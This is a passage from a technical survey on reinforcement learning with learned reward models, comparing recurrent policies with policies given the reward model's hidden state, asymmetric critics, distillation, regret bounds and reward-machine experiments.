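| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

With the sparse reward and no bonus, every network with a memory succeeded in only 14% to 20% of episodes. The aligned reward raised the success rate to 75% for RetNet and 67% for GatedDeltaNet, but only to 31% for the GRU. So the reward can train a network to keep useful information in memory, but how much it helps depends heavily on the network.

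The penalty column is the clearest case of a missing gradient. The best possible behaviour is the same as with the sparse reward, because an agent can avoid every penalty. But the agents learned to stay on tiles they knew to be safe, and none reached the goal in 20 million steps, so they had no success to learn from. With a bonus, every run for which Malegaonkar and colleagues list the first success reached the goal within 10,000 steps.

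It is hard to predict whether a dense learned reward would act like the aligned reward or the distractor. In the Key task, a helpful learned reward would give the agent something for picking up the key. The value of the key zone would then depend on whether the agent had already been there, so training would encourage the memory to record the visit even before any agent had reached the treasure. However, an accurate reward model can do little of this. Early and colleagues' training data include trajectories with the key and no treasure, whose return is 0, so rewarding the key would be an error on all of them unless the model subtracted the reward later. The funnel of small rewards in Lunar Lander suggests that reward models do sometimes depart from the true rule in useful ways, but these departures are still errors, and nothing in the reward model's training steers its errors towards what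 a policy needs to remember.

Errors of the other kind may do a lot of harm even when they add little to the reward model's loss. The distractor can never give enough reward to make farming it worthwhile, yet it cut success to between 2% and 7%. In the Key task, the best reward model's squared error per step averaged 0.001, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03, some 40 times the distractor's reward. The comparison is loose, since a few large errors could account for the average and the total reward is far higher in the Key task than in MysteryPath. Still, it suggests checking what the reward model predicts where the true reward is 0.

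The study used only hand-designed rewards. The aligned reward comes from a program with access to the invisible path, so the study didn't test whether a reward model could learn what matters.

#### When one bit is enough

MysteryPath requires much more memory than the Key task. MemoryS13, another of Malegaonkar and colleagues' tasks, requires only one bit. The agent looks at an object near the start, walks down a corridor and picks the matching object at a junction. With a narrow field of view and no bonus, the GRU, the LSTM and RetNet stayed at chance, 49% to 50%. With the E3B bonus they reached 92%, 98% and 91%. The difficulty for these networks was getting the agent to look at the object, and they remembered the bit easily once it did.

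The Key task probably belongs with this one, so a recurrent policy that fails there may need an exploration bonus more than a better network. But a bonus can also lower performance. On MysteryPath, adding E3B to the aligned reward reduced RetNet from 75% to 61% and the GRU from 31% to 18%. If the learned reward already guides the agent well, training without a bonus is worth trying first.

In a third task, the agent sees ten symbols and has to repeat them in reverse order. The GRU and the LSTM succeeded about 90% of the time, while RetNet and Mamba-2 almost never did, so the MysteryPath results don't establish which network is best overall. The GRU can evidently store ten symbols, so a simple lack of storage may not explain its trouble with the invisible path in MysteryPath. The longer episodes or the training settings, which were the same for all networks within a task, could also be responsible.

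### Treating a change of memory as an action

Backpropagation through time needs a memory that changes smoothly, so that gradients can pass through it. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an Agent State-Markov policy, whose memory $m_t$ is one of a few discrete states. The agent samples this state, just as it samples its actions. One network gives the probabilities $\nu(m_t \mid m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ of the next memory state, and another gives the probabilities $\phi(a_t \mid m_t)$ of the actions.

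Training adjusts the parameters θ of both networks for the same goal, a high return $J$. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} G_t\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \nu(m_t \mid m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t) + \nabla_\theta \log \phi(a_t \mid m_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $G_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ to the end of the episode. Each term involves only one step's memory and action. If a good result follows a change of memory, that change becomes more likely in future, just as an action would, and no gradient has to travel back through the steps in between.

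The policy network reads only $m_t$, so the memory must also contain whatever the agent needs to know about its current position. In the Key task, five memory states would be enough if we ignore the noise: "left", "right", "down", "up" and "stay". The agent switches from "down" to "up" when it enters the key zone, and from "up" to "stay" when it reaches the treasure. Halfway between the zones, the state shows whether the agent has the key, because it is "up" if the agent has it and "down" otherwise.

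This method still needs rewarded visits. Learning when to switch memory states and learning to act differently in them also depend on each other. If the policy acts the same way in both states, later rewards are equal on average whether or not the agent switches its memory in the key zone, so the expected gradient doesn't favor switching. Only small differences between the two states, left over from the random initial weights, can start the learning.

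Kar and colleagues prove that the average squared size of the gradient shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ training episodes. The leading term of their bound also grows with the length of an episode to the power 3.5, so doubling the length makes that term about 11 times as large. A gradient of zero means that no small change improves the policy. This can be true of a policy that ignores its memory, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent learns to remember the key.

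They tested the method on five tasks with 3 to 8 memory states:

- a maze with 11 positions, of which the agent can tell only 7 groups apart;
- a hallway where the agent sees only the walls next to it;
- a simulated patient whose toxicity and resistance to treatment build up unseen;
- a machine with hidden wear;
- a pole to balance on a cart, with only the velocities visible.

Each agent trained for a million steps, with ten runs per task. The comparison methods, AIS-KL and AIS-MMD, train the memory to predict what comes next rather than for reward. The Agent State-Markov agents had better learning curves on all five tasks, and their best checkpoints had the highest median performance on each. Kar and colleagues graph the results without listing the returns, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to state. The Agent State-Markov agents' learning curves also fluctuated more in the two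 navigation tasks, which fits a method that credits every choice with everything that happened afterwards.

The results favour training the memory for reward over training it for prediction, at least on small tasks. They don't include an ordinary recurrent policy trained on the same rewards with backpropagation through time, which is the comparison a developer would most want. All five tasks use hand-written rewards, and in most of them the hidden facts affect what happens next, whereas a reward model's hidden state affects only the reward.

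## Using the reward model's state only during training

A recurrent policy is slow to learn what to remember because it learns only from rewards, which come late in the Key task. The reward model already runs throughout training, and its state records whether the agent has the key. A developer can use that state to guide training and still deploy a recurrent policy that runs without the reward model. The developer can give the state to the critic, use it as a training target for the policy's memory, or give it to a teacher that the policy imitates.

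Researchers call information privileged if it is available only in training. In most of their experiments, this information is all or part of a simulator's state. None of the works in this section uses a reward model learned from human judgements, so applying their results to one is an inference. A simulator's state often contains facts that the policy can't work out from its observations, whereas $h_t$ is a function of the history if the policy and the reward model receive the same inputs.

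### A critic that receives the reward-model state

The critic can have inputs that the actor lacks because only training uses it. Let $\tau_t$ be the history of observations and actions up to step $t$, including the current observation. The critic estimates a value $V(\tau_t, h_t)$, and each step produces an error

$$e_t = r_t + \gamma V(\tau_{t+1}, h_{t+1}) - V(\tau_t, h_t).$$

A positive error means that the step went better than the critic expected. The actor's parameters θ then move along

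$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t e_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \tau_t)\Big],$$

which makes actions with positive errors more likely, while the critic trains to reduce $e_t^2$. This is the update that Baisero and Amato (2021) proposed in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, with $h_t$ in place of the simulator's state.

The critic needs the history as well as $(s_t, h_t)$. This pair is a Markov state for the learned reward, but it doesn't show what the actor remembers. Suppose two agents with the key are at (0.5, 0.5) at step 40. The first remembers that it has the key, so it goes up and collects 58 rewards. The second forgot when it stepped sideways out of the key zone, so it goes back down and collects 54. If both cases are equally common, a critic that receives only the pair learns a value of 56 for each (with γ = 1). The step that led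 to this point then gets too little credit in the first case and too much in the second. More data won't correct this, because 56 is the right average for the pair.

Baisero and Amato prove the general result with the same kind of contradiction. If two histories lead to the same state but the policy acts differently after them, their values can differ, and a single value for the state can't equal both. They also show that a state's value is generally not well defined for a policy with memory, because it would have to be an average over past histories of every length, and no fixed probability distribution over those histories exists. In practice, the critic's target keeps changing with the latest data.

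Adding the history solves both problems. Baisero and Amato show that $V(\tau_t, s_t)$, averaged over the states possible given the history, equals the ordinary history value. The gradient is therefore correct on average, and the only drawback is some noise, which disappears when the history determines the state. The history does determine $h_t$, so an exact $V(\tau_t, h_t)$ is identical to $V(\tau_t)$.

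Passing $h_t$ to the critic can still help, because $h_t$ is a ready-made feature of the history that the critic would otherwise have to learn. Baisero and Amato conjecture that even a simulator's state helps mainly in this way. In the Key task, the critic could learn the key's value after the first few rewarded visits, without first learning to keep track of whether the agent has it. The error $e_t$ would then be positive when an agent with the key goes up from the middle and negative when it goes down, so the actor would get a signal two steps after leaving the key zone. The actor would still have to learn by itself to remember that it has the key.

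The bias in the pair-only critic comes from using $V(s_{t+1}, h_{t+1})$ as a stand-in for later rewards. If the developer instead uses the rewards actually collected until the end of the episode, the estimate is noisier, but subtracting $V(s_t, h_t)$ adds no bias because subtracting a function of the history never changes the average gradient. The bias also disappears once the actor behaves the same way whenever the pair is the same, but that is unlikely early in training.

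#### Results with simulator states

Baisero and Amato compared critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs each. In the two Heaven-Hell tasks, an agent must choose between two exits at a fork and can find out which is good by first visiting a priest. Only agents whose critic received both the history and the state learned to do this. The state shows which exit is good but not whether the agent has visited the priest, so a state-only critic can't give credit for the visit. Agents with state-only critics also failed completely on two memory tasks, and their performance on a cleaning task collapsed after a while. Critics with both inputs did better than critics with either input alone on two shopping tasks, and matched the better of those on the rest.

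The Heaven-Hell result may have little bearing on $h_t$. In Heaven-Hell, the critic received a fact that the actor could learn only by acting, whereas the key bit can be inferred from the agent's positions.

In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) extended the proof from the full state to any signal that depends on it. Their theorem covers $h_t$ if we count it as part of an enlarged state. On twelve benchmark tasks, critics with a selected signal often did as well as or better than those with the full state. But the ordinary critic did best on the Repeat First task, and on another task the full state seemed to hinder learning.

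They also built a random environment in which two hidden features determined nearly all of the reward. Giving the critic both features along with the agent's observations raised the total return over training by about 16%. Adding one irrelevant feature reduced the gain to 12%, though these differences are about as large as the variation between runs. An extracted automaton state might therefore be a better input for the critic than a hidden vector that also encodes the starting position.

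One of their two tests for choosing a signal is misleading for $h_t$. It predicts the signal and the return from the history, then checks whether the remaining errors are related. A good enough model of the history predicts $h_t$ without error, so $h_t$ would appear uninformative even if it greatly reduced what the critic had to learn. The other test is more suitable for $h_t$. It trains one critic with the signal and one without it, then compares their predictions on held-out episodes.

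#### How much the theory explains

Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, asked why the extra input speeds up learning. They compared a critic that reads only the agent's memory with one that also reads the environment's state, and derived an upper limit on the error of each after a finite number of updates. Both limits include terms for too few updates, for the critic's limited form and for the mismatch between the states it trains on and those it uses as targets. The memory-only critic has one more term, which for one-step updates is an average over memory states of

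$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} \gamma^k\, \lVert \hat b_k - b_k \rVert_{\mathrm{TV}}\Big].$$

Here $b_k$ is the probability distribution over states given the full history, and $\hat b_k$ is the distribution given only the memory. The distance between them is 0 if they agree and at most 1. Suppose half the agents have the key and the memory contains nothing about it. Then $\hat b_k$ gives a probability of 0.5 to having the key, $b_k$ gives either 0 or 1, and the distance is 0.5. Once the memory records the key, the distance is 0 and the extra input $h_t$ no longer has this advantage. The critic should therefore benefit most from $h_t$ early in training.

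The formula identifies a source of error but can greatly overstate its size. With γ = 0.99 and a distance of 0.5 at every step, the term comes to 10,000, even though no value can exceed 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proof assumes a fixed rule for updating the memory and a critic that is linear in given features. Another error term, for the estimate of the policy gradient, can be larger with the extra input.

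In the analysis, the critic receives the environment's state $s_t$ and the agent's memory $m_t$, which together form a Markov state. This suggests a simple design for a learned reward, in which the critic also receives the reward model's hidden state $h_t$. With $(s_t, h_t, m_t)$ as input, the critic can be an ordinary memoryless network. Its gradients should not flow into $m_t$, since Ni and colleagues found that sharing a recurrent network between actor and critic can ruin training. The critic also has to keep adapting during training, because the way the actor's memory encodes information changes.

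### Training the memory to predict the reward-model state

A more direct approach is to train the policy's memory to contain $h_t$. A small extra network $g$ reads the memory and tries to reproduce the vector, and training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + \lambda \sum_t \lVert g(m_t) - h_t \rVert^2,$$

where λ sets the weight of the second term, called an auxiliary loss. For an automaton state $u_t$, the second term becomes $-\lambda \sum_t \log g_{u_t}(m_t)$, where $g_u(m_t)$ is the probability that $g$ gives to state $u$. The wrapper only has to save the reward-model state with each step. After training, the developer discards $g$ along with the reward model.

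This removes the main obstacle for a recurrent policy in the Key task. The memory gets an error signal on the step after the agent enters the key zone, before any agent has reached the treasure. After that, the memory only has to carry the key bit forward at each step. The actor has much the same task as an augmented policy, since its input already includes whether the agent has the key.

The loss can also train the memory on the wrong things:

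- It weights each entry of $h_t$ by its size, which may have little to do with the reward. If an LSTM's output changes by only 0.01 when the agent picks up the key, a memory that ignores the key adds at most 0.0001 to the squared error. The cell vector or an automaton state would be a better target.
- An accurate prediction of the whole vector includes the starting position and any drift. Learning these takes up capacity and could make the policy act on the reward model's mistakes. Lowering λ towards zero late in training would let the memory drop what the policy doesn't need.
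- The target is impossible to predict in a training stretch that leaves out the visit to the key zone, so here too it is safer to train on whole episodes.

Baisero and Amato mention a close precedent, belief-grounded networks, which use an auxiliary task to reconstruct the belief about the hidden state. *Reinformed Dreamer* (Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues, 2026) studies the idea in agents that learn a model of their environment and train their policy on imagined trajectories. An earlier version, the Informed Dreamer, learned to predict the reward and the next piece of privileged information from the history. Its training signal was weakened because its encoder received only the observation, which may contain little information about the privileged information. The new version adds a second encoder that receives the privileged information during training and guides the encoder that the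 deployed agent uses.

In one group of tasks, for example, the agent observes a noisy altitude on a mountain, while the privileged information is its exact position and orientation. Over three groups of tasks, with five runs each, the new agent matched or beat both the Informed Dreamer and a version without privileged information in all but four environments. Training took about 20% longer. These agents are very different from a plain recurrent policy with one extra loss, so the results are better evidence for the general idea than for the formula above. According to the paper, there is still no detailed theoretical explanation of why such losses help. The paper's fix may also matter less for $h_t$, because the history and the new observation already determine it.

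### Distilling an augmented teacher

Distillation trains one policy to imitate another. Here the teacher is an augmented policy $\pi_T(a \mid s, h)$, which learns first and from rewards, and the student is a recurrent policy $\pi_S(a \mid m)$. The student minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s_t, h_t)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot \mid m_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's action probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero only if they are equal. The student needs no rewards, and the deployed student needs neither the teacher nor the reward model.

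The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains the student on trajectories recorded from the teacher. In the Key task, a good teacher moving up through the middle has the key, and one moving down doesn't, so the student can match the teacher perfectly there by repeating its own previous action. If the student makes one wrong move upward without the key, it continues to the treasure. It then stays there for no reward, because the teacher always had the key in the treasure zone in the recorded trajectories.

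DAgger, a standard imitation algorithm, avoids this by letting the student make its own mistakes:

1. The student acts in the environment while the reward model updates $h_t$ alongside.
2. At every step, the teacher gives the action it would have chosen for $(s_t, h_t)$.
3. The developer adds these labelled steps to the data and trains the student on all of it.
4. The student acts again, and the cycle repeats.

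The data now include students that move up without the key, labelled "down", and repeating the last action no longer fits.

Unlike the auxiliary loss, distillation trains the student to remember only what changes the teacher's actions, so the student can ignore much of the irrelevant content of $h_t$. But distillation gives the memory no signal until the teacher's actions differ. In the corridor task from the previous section, a teacher that has seen the object walks the same way whichever object it was, so the error appears only at the junction, and its gradient has to travel back along the whole corridor. The auxiliary loss would give the memory a signal at every step, and a developer can use both.

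### The imitation gap

In the earlier example with a key in one of two boxes, where only the reward model has the camera feed, a teacher that receives the hidden vector goes straight to the correct box. The student minimises the loss above by copying the teacher's average behaviour, which means picking each box half the time. If the student could look through a window first, it would not learn to, because the teacher never needs to look. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) named this problem the imitation gap and proposed it as a reason imitating a better-informed teacher can produce a worse policy.

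*PAST* (2026), a paper on language models, gives an extreme example. A response is a string of bits, and a checker accepts it only if all the bits are equal. The student picks each bit at random, with 0 and 1 equally likely, so it succeeds on a ten-bit string 0.2% of the time. The teacher is given the last bit of the student's finished response and outputs that bit at every position, so it always succeeds. But the student's last bit is independent of the earlier ones. Averaged over both values of that bit, the teacher is equally likely to output 0 or 1 at each position, just like the student, so training the student to imitate the teacher doesn't change it.

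*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the best student under this loss matches the teacher's average over the information the student lacks. In its experiments, a teacher with the reference answer could rescue 77% of a small model's failed attempts, compared with 37% for the student. Giving the teacher the state of a reward model that reads a reference answer could create the same gap.

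When $h_t$ is a function of the shared history, there is nothing to average over. The student can in principle compute $h_t$ exactly and choose the teacher's action every time, which brings the loss to zero. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, give a bound that shows what remains. For returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a student that guesses the hidden state and then acts like the teacher loses at most

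$$2\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \max_x b_t(x)\big] + \sum_t \mathbb{E}\,\lVert b_t - \tilde b_t \rVert_1.$$

Here $b_t(x)$ is the probability of hidden state $x$ given the history, and $\tilde b_t(x)$ is the student's estimate of it. The first sum measures the uncertainty that even a perfect student would have. It is zero for $h_t$ because the history determines $h_t$. The second sum measures the student's errors. If the student is certain but wrong about the key on 0.1% of steps, each such step adds 2, so the sum over 100 steps is 0.2 and the student could lose up to a fifth of the maximum return.

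Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*. They show that distillation can miss near-optimal policies even when observations are informative, but that the experience and computation it needs grow only polynomially under a condition they call deterministic filter. A filter is a rule for updating what one knows about a hidden state. The reward model's $\delta$ is a deterministic rule of this kind, so it seems to fit the condition.

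The gap returns when the student's memory is too short. Song and colleagues gave their students the last three observations of simulated walking robots. As they added more noise to the motors, distillation became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning. Training the teacher with some added noise helped, which they link to smoother behaviour that is easier to copy. In the Key task, noise in the agent's movements is harmless because the student sees the resulting positions, but a student given only the last three observations would not be able to remember the key.

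If the reward model has inputs that the student lacks, the developer can restrict the teacher. *RAIL* (2026) and *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) train the teacher on a representation that contains only what teacher and student can both observe, so that the student can copy whatever the teacher learns. Both report better students than strong baselines, the second in two environments designed to expose the gap between teacher and student. A teacher without the camera feed would have a reason to look through the window, and the student could learn to do the same. The other common remedy is to continue training the student on rewards after distillation, and a critic that receives $h_t$ could help there too.

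## Comparing how much experience each design needs

Most of these designs can reach the same return in principle, so the practical comparison is between the resources they need to reach it. These resources are people's judgements, the trajectories they judge, the steps the policy takes in the environment while it learns, and computer time.

Both designs need the same judgements and trajectories to train the reward model, and these trajectories can make up most of the total experience. If the hidden vector halved the policy's training in one of Early and colleagues' navigation tasks, the total number of steps, including those in the reward model's data, would fall from 540,000 to 520,000, less than 4%. The reduction matters more when the reward model can learn from old recordings but the policy has to train on a live robot.

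Giving the policy the hidden vector requires no further labels, because the reward model already computes it. A recurrent policy also needs no further labels, but it usually takes more steps and computer time to train. An extracted automaton needs event detectors, a fitting procedure and a person to investigate where it disagrees with the network. In *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021), fitting reward machines to a million recorded steps took under two and a half minutes with 62 parallel workers, but building the detectors and checking the result probably take far longer.

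### Counting histories

Suppose a task has 10 states, 5 actions and episodes of 20 steps. Each step has 50 possible state-action pairs, so there are $50^{20}$, or about $10^{34}$, possible histories. A learner that stores a separate value for each history will almost never see the same one twice. Even if the environment is deterministic and always starts in the same state, the actions alone can produce $5^{20}$, or about $10^{14}$, histories.

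If one bit of memory is enough, as in the Key task, an augmented policy has only 10 × 2 = 20 inputs to tell apart (400 if it also needs the time step). With 5 actions, the 20 inputs give 100 action values to learn.

A recurrent policy doesn't have to learn about each of the $10^{34}$ histories separately, because it applies the same update rule at every step. For a one-bit memory, that rule is a table with an entry of 0 or 1 for each combination of bit, state and action, or 2 × 10 × 5 = 100 entries. There are $2^{100}$ such tables, about $10^{30}$, but in ordinary supervised learning the number of examples needed to identify one grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The policy therefore has about 100 binary values to learn. A neural network may have fewer to learn, since what it learns about one position in the key zone carries over to neighboring positions.

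By this count, the recurrent policy has perhaps a few times as much to learn as the augmented one. But the count leaves out how hard it is to learn the table from delayed rewards.

An agent can save more experience by using the fact that the memory does not affect the environment. In the example, the joined process has 100 pairs of joined state and action, but the environment's transitions depend on only 50. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) presents QR-Max, an algorithm that learns each environment transition once and reuses it for every automaton state. QR-Max has a better bound on the experience needed than R-Max, an older algorithm, has when run on the joined states. The saving grows with the size of the memory. With the 51 charge levels of Charger and the same 10 states, there are 2,550 joined pairs but still only 50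 in the environment. QR-Max works with tables, so its guarantee does not extend to neural networks, but counterfactual experience also relies on the memory not affecting the environment.

### Bounds for learners that model the hidden state

Kausik and colleagues prove theorems that formalize the counting argument. They measure experience by regret. The regret in each training episode is the best policy's expected return minus that of the policy the learner used, and the sum over $K$ episodes is the total expected return lost during training.

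Their algorithm POR-UCRL keeps every model of the environment and of the reward that is still consistent with the data. In each episode, it follows the policy that would do best under the most favourable of these models. With high probability, its regret is at most of the order

$$\Big(pS\sqrt{HA} + \sum_{t}\sqrt{d_{E,t}\,d_{C,t}}\Big)\sqrt{K},$$

if we leave out logarithmic factors. $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the length of an episode, and $p$ is the number of steps in an episode at which a person gives feedback. The sum runs over those steps. Both $d_{E,t}$ and $d_{C,t}$ measure how complicated the reward can be. Roughly, $d_{E,t}$ is how many trajectories can surprise the learner before it can predict the rest, and $d_{C,t}$ is the logarithm of the number of noticeably different reward functions.

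The first term comes from learning how the environment changes from step to step. In the example with 10 states and one judgement per episode, it is $10 \times \sqrt{20 \times 5} = 100$. A learner that uses naive history summaries treats every history as a separate state, which replaces $S$ with a number of the order $(SA)^{\Omega(H)}$, where the exponent $\Omega(H)$ grows at least in proportion to the episode's length. This raises the first term in the example from 100 to about $10^{35}$.

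The second term is the price of learning the reward together with its hidden state. In the designs compared here, the reward model has already paid it. A policy that trains on a frozen reward model and receives its hidden vector faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so something like the first term should be all that remains. (Kausik and colleagues don't analyse this case.)

If a task requires memory, more experience does not make up for a policy's lack of it. In another of their examples, the environment has two states, and each is equally likely at the next step whatever the agent does. The agent has to choose one action until the second state appears and the other action from then on. A policy with memory earns 1 in every episode. A memoryless policy averages at most 0.75 however long it trains, even if it observes the time step.

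### The combination lock

In Kausik and colleagues' combination lock, the learner that uses whole histories has the better guarantee. The lock has $H$ digits with $A$ options each. An agent turns the dials in order and sometimes hears a click, but only if every digit so far is right. The environment has a single state, so all the difficulty comes from the reward, whose hidden state is the list of digits chosen so far.

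If a combination lock has six digits with ten options each, and each correct digit always makes an audible click, a person would need at most 60 tries, ten for each digit. Trying complete combinations could take a million. The shortcut exists because the hidden state is recursive, meaning each value follows from the one before.

POR-UCRL cannot use the shortcut because it learns a separate reward function for each step. What it learns about the third digit does not narrow its search for the fourth, and its guarantee grows exponentially with the number of digits. GOLF, an older algorithm, can treat the whole history as its state and learn action values for it. The Bellman equation links the values at successive steps, so once the values for the earlier digits are accurate, only the $A$ options for the next digit remain uncertain. Kausik and colleagues define a measure of difficulty that takes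 this order into account. For the lock it equals $A$, while the usual measure is at least $A^H - 2$. In the six-digit example, their measure is 10 and the usual one is at least 999,998.

Both figures appear in upper bounds on regret, and an algorithm may do much better than its bound. The advantage also depends on hearing clicks before the last digit. If feedback comes only after that digit, every algorithm's regret is at least on the order of $\sqrt{A^H K}$. A reward model that outputs a number at every step provides clicks only if the numbers reflect partial progress. An accurate reward model for the Key task gives no reward for picking up the key, so the task is like a short lock that clicks only when it opens.

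Kausik and colleagues conclude from the lock that, in practice, one network should estimate the action values at all steps, instead of a separate network for each. Recurrent networks already do this. Kausik and colleagues also recommend learning values from the history when feedback has a recursive structure, which is encouraging for recurrent policies.

The theory compares two classes of algorithms, but neither matches the neural policies in question, so finding out which policy needs fewer steps requires training both. POR-UCRL must infer the hidden state from feedback, whereas an augmented policy receives it. GOLF searches a class of value functions for those that fit the data, but training an LSTM by gradient descent may never find the function that such a search would.

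### Experiments with machines and recurrent agents

Nobody appears to have compared the two designs using a reward model learned from human judgements. In the closest experiments, one agent receives the state of a reward machine and another relies on a recurrent network.

Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues used three tasks set in three rooms joined by a hallway. The agent sees only the room it is in, and its moves fail 5% of the time.

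- In the cookie task, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms. Each cookie is worth 1, and an episode lasts 5,000 steps.
- In the symbol task, a sign in one room shows which symbol to visit elsewhere. The right symbol gives 1 and a wrong one −1.
- In the two-keys task, the agent has to open two doors with different keys, carrying one key at a time, to reach a coffee worth 1.

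Their agent first acted at random for 200,000 steps. A search procedure then looked for the machine of at most ten states that best predicted which events could follow which, and the policy received the machine's current state. Three of the baseline agents, A3C, ACER and PPO, used an LSTM as memory. A fourth, a deep Q-network, received the last ten observations. All of them also received the output of the event detectors.

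The agents with learned machines reached the best possible policy in the cookie task and came close to it in the symbol task. The recurrent agents beat random behaviour but made little progress in any of the three tasks. Toro Icarte and colleagues plot the returns every 10,000 steps but do not list the values. In the two-keys task, the agents did considerably better when the learner replayed experience across machine states than when it only took the state as an input. This replay also made training less stable when a weaker search procedure had supplied the machine, presumably because errors in the machine do more harm when the learner relies on it more.

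This result has limited bearing on reward models. In the cookie task, the reward depends only on whether the agent has just eaten a cookie, so a reward model needs no memory to predict it, and its hidden vector need not record where the cookie might be. The same is true of the coffee in the two-keys task. Only the symbol task's reward depends on something the agent saw earlier. The memory in the successful machines came from predicting events in the environment, not from a reward model's state.

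Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, used tasks closer to the Key task. An agent moves around a grid that contains a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava, and receives either its coordinates or an image of the grid. Both show its current position, but the reward depends on which items it has already visited. Four of the eight tasks require the agent to visit items in any order or a given order, and the other four also forbid certain items.

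Umili and colleagues trained every agent with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm. One agent had an LSTM, another received the true machine state, and a third received a state estimated by a neural reward machine. In a neural reward machine, the developer supplies the automaton and a network learns to recognise the items from the rewards. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with five runs per task and a maximum return of 100. The results are reported as learning curves, without a table of scores. Agents given the estimated state earned returns close to those of agents given the true state, while the LSTM agents generally did much worse and often settled early on a poor policy.

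The rewards in these tasks rise as the automaton gets closer to its goal. The LSTM agents struggled even with this feedback on partial progress, but they also had less information than the agents with the automaton, which started with the complete structure of the task.

### Newer comparisons

*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) removes that advantage. Its network learns both the automaton and the items, using only the observations and rewards from the agent's episodes. The network trains at regular intervals to predict the reward at every step, and the policy receives the network's current state as a list of probabilities. This is close to an augmented policy with a recurrent reward model, but the network learns from true step rewards instead of human judgements and keeps changing while the policy learns.

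Over five runs per task, these agents generally did better than the recurrent ones, most clearly on tasks with forbidden items. Dewidar and Umili suggest that the immediate penalties in those tasks make it easier to learn what the items mean. Allowing 30 automaton states instead of 5 made hardly any difference, so a developer may not need to know the right number of states. However, Dewidar and Umili did set the number of event types to the correct value of five.

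Both kinds of agent learned from the same rewards here, so the difference probably comes from how they trained their memory. One kind trained it to predict rewards, while the other trained it to improve the policy. If this explanation is right, a policy given a reward model's hidden vector should also have an advantage, because the reward model's memory learns from prediction too.

Varricchione and colleagues, whose machines have a stack, ran a comparison in Waterworld, a continuous environment. The agent first touches eight balls numbered 2 to 9 in any order. It then touches a ball marked 0 or 1 eight times, matching the even and odd numbers from the first stage in reverse order. There are 70 possible sequences to remember, but an agent with the machine receives only the symbol it needs next.

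All three agents learned with PPO. On the smaller of two maps, the agent with the machine succeeded almost from the start, the LSTM agent improved considerably but remained erratic, and the agent without memory improved only near the end. On the larger map, the agent with the machine succeeded consistently from the 20th training episode, and the other two never learned the task. Limited memory capacity alone is unlikely to explain the LSTM agent's failure, since LSTMs in Malegaonkar and colleagues' experiments learned to repeat ten symbols backwards. The machine in Waterworld was correct and written by hand, so this experiment shows the benefit of a perfect state, and a learned hidden vector may help less.

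### Were the recurrent agents too weak?

All four studies favour the supplied state, but their recurrent agents may have been poorly tuned, as Ni and colleagues argued of earlier comparisons.

The objection is weakest against Toro Icarte and colleagues. They ran each LSTM agent at least 30 times per task with randomly chosen network sizes and learning rates, and plotted the best result from any run at each point in training. For their own method they plotted the median of 30 runs. This comparison favours the recurrent agents, which still made little progress. However, they left most other settings at their defaults. Two of the three LSTM agents also used on-policy algorithms, while the agents with machines used off-policy ones. In Ni and colleagues' tests, recurrent agents generally did worse with on-policy algorithms.

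This objection is stronger against the two studies of neural reward machines, which used the same settings for all methods. That isn't necessarily fair, because a recurrent network may need a different learning rate or longer training sequences. The 2024 study updated the policy every five steps. If gradients stopped at each update, its LSTM agents had much the same handicap as Li and colleagues' recurrent agents.

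Supplying the policy with a good state probably reduces the experience it needs, especially when it must remember several things in order. The size of the saving is unknown because none of these studies included a well-tuned off-policy recurrent agent that trains on whole episodes, which might close most of the gap.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with one frozen reward model learned from labelled trajectories and train four policies on its rewards:

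| Policy | Input at each step | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | $s_t$ | Shows how much the task needs memory |
| Augmented | $s_t$ and $h_t$ | Relies on the reward model's memory alone |
| Recurrent | $s_t$ and its own memory | Has to learn what to remember |
| Recurrent, with the hidden vector | $s_t$, $h_t$ and its own memory | Shows whether a second memory helps or gets in the way |

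None of the studies above includes the last policy, the recurrent one that receives $h_t$. Without it, a good result for the augmented policy could come from the information in $h_t$ or from avoiding the difficulties of recurrent training. If the recurrent policy with $h_t$ learns as fast as the augmented one, then recurrence itself doesn't slow learning, and a recurrent policy without $h_t$ that learns slowly must be slow because it has to learn what to remember.

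Early and colleagues' tasks would suit the test, since they come with a true reward and the published reward models already work on them. The version of the Key task with a blocked doorway would also be worth adding. The recurrent policy with $h_t$ should do best there because it can keep track of the doorway in its own memory.

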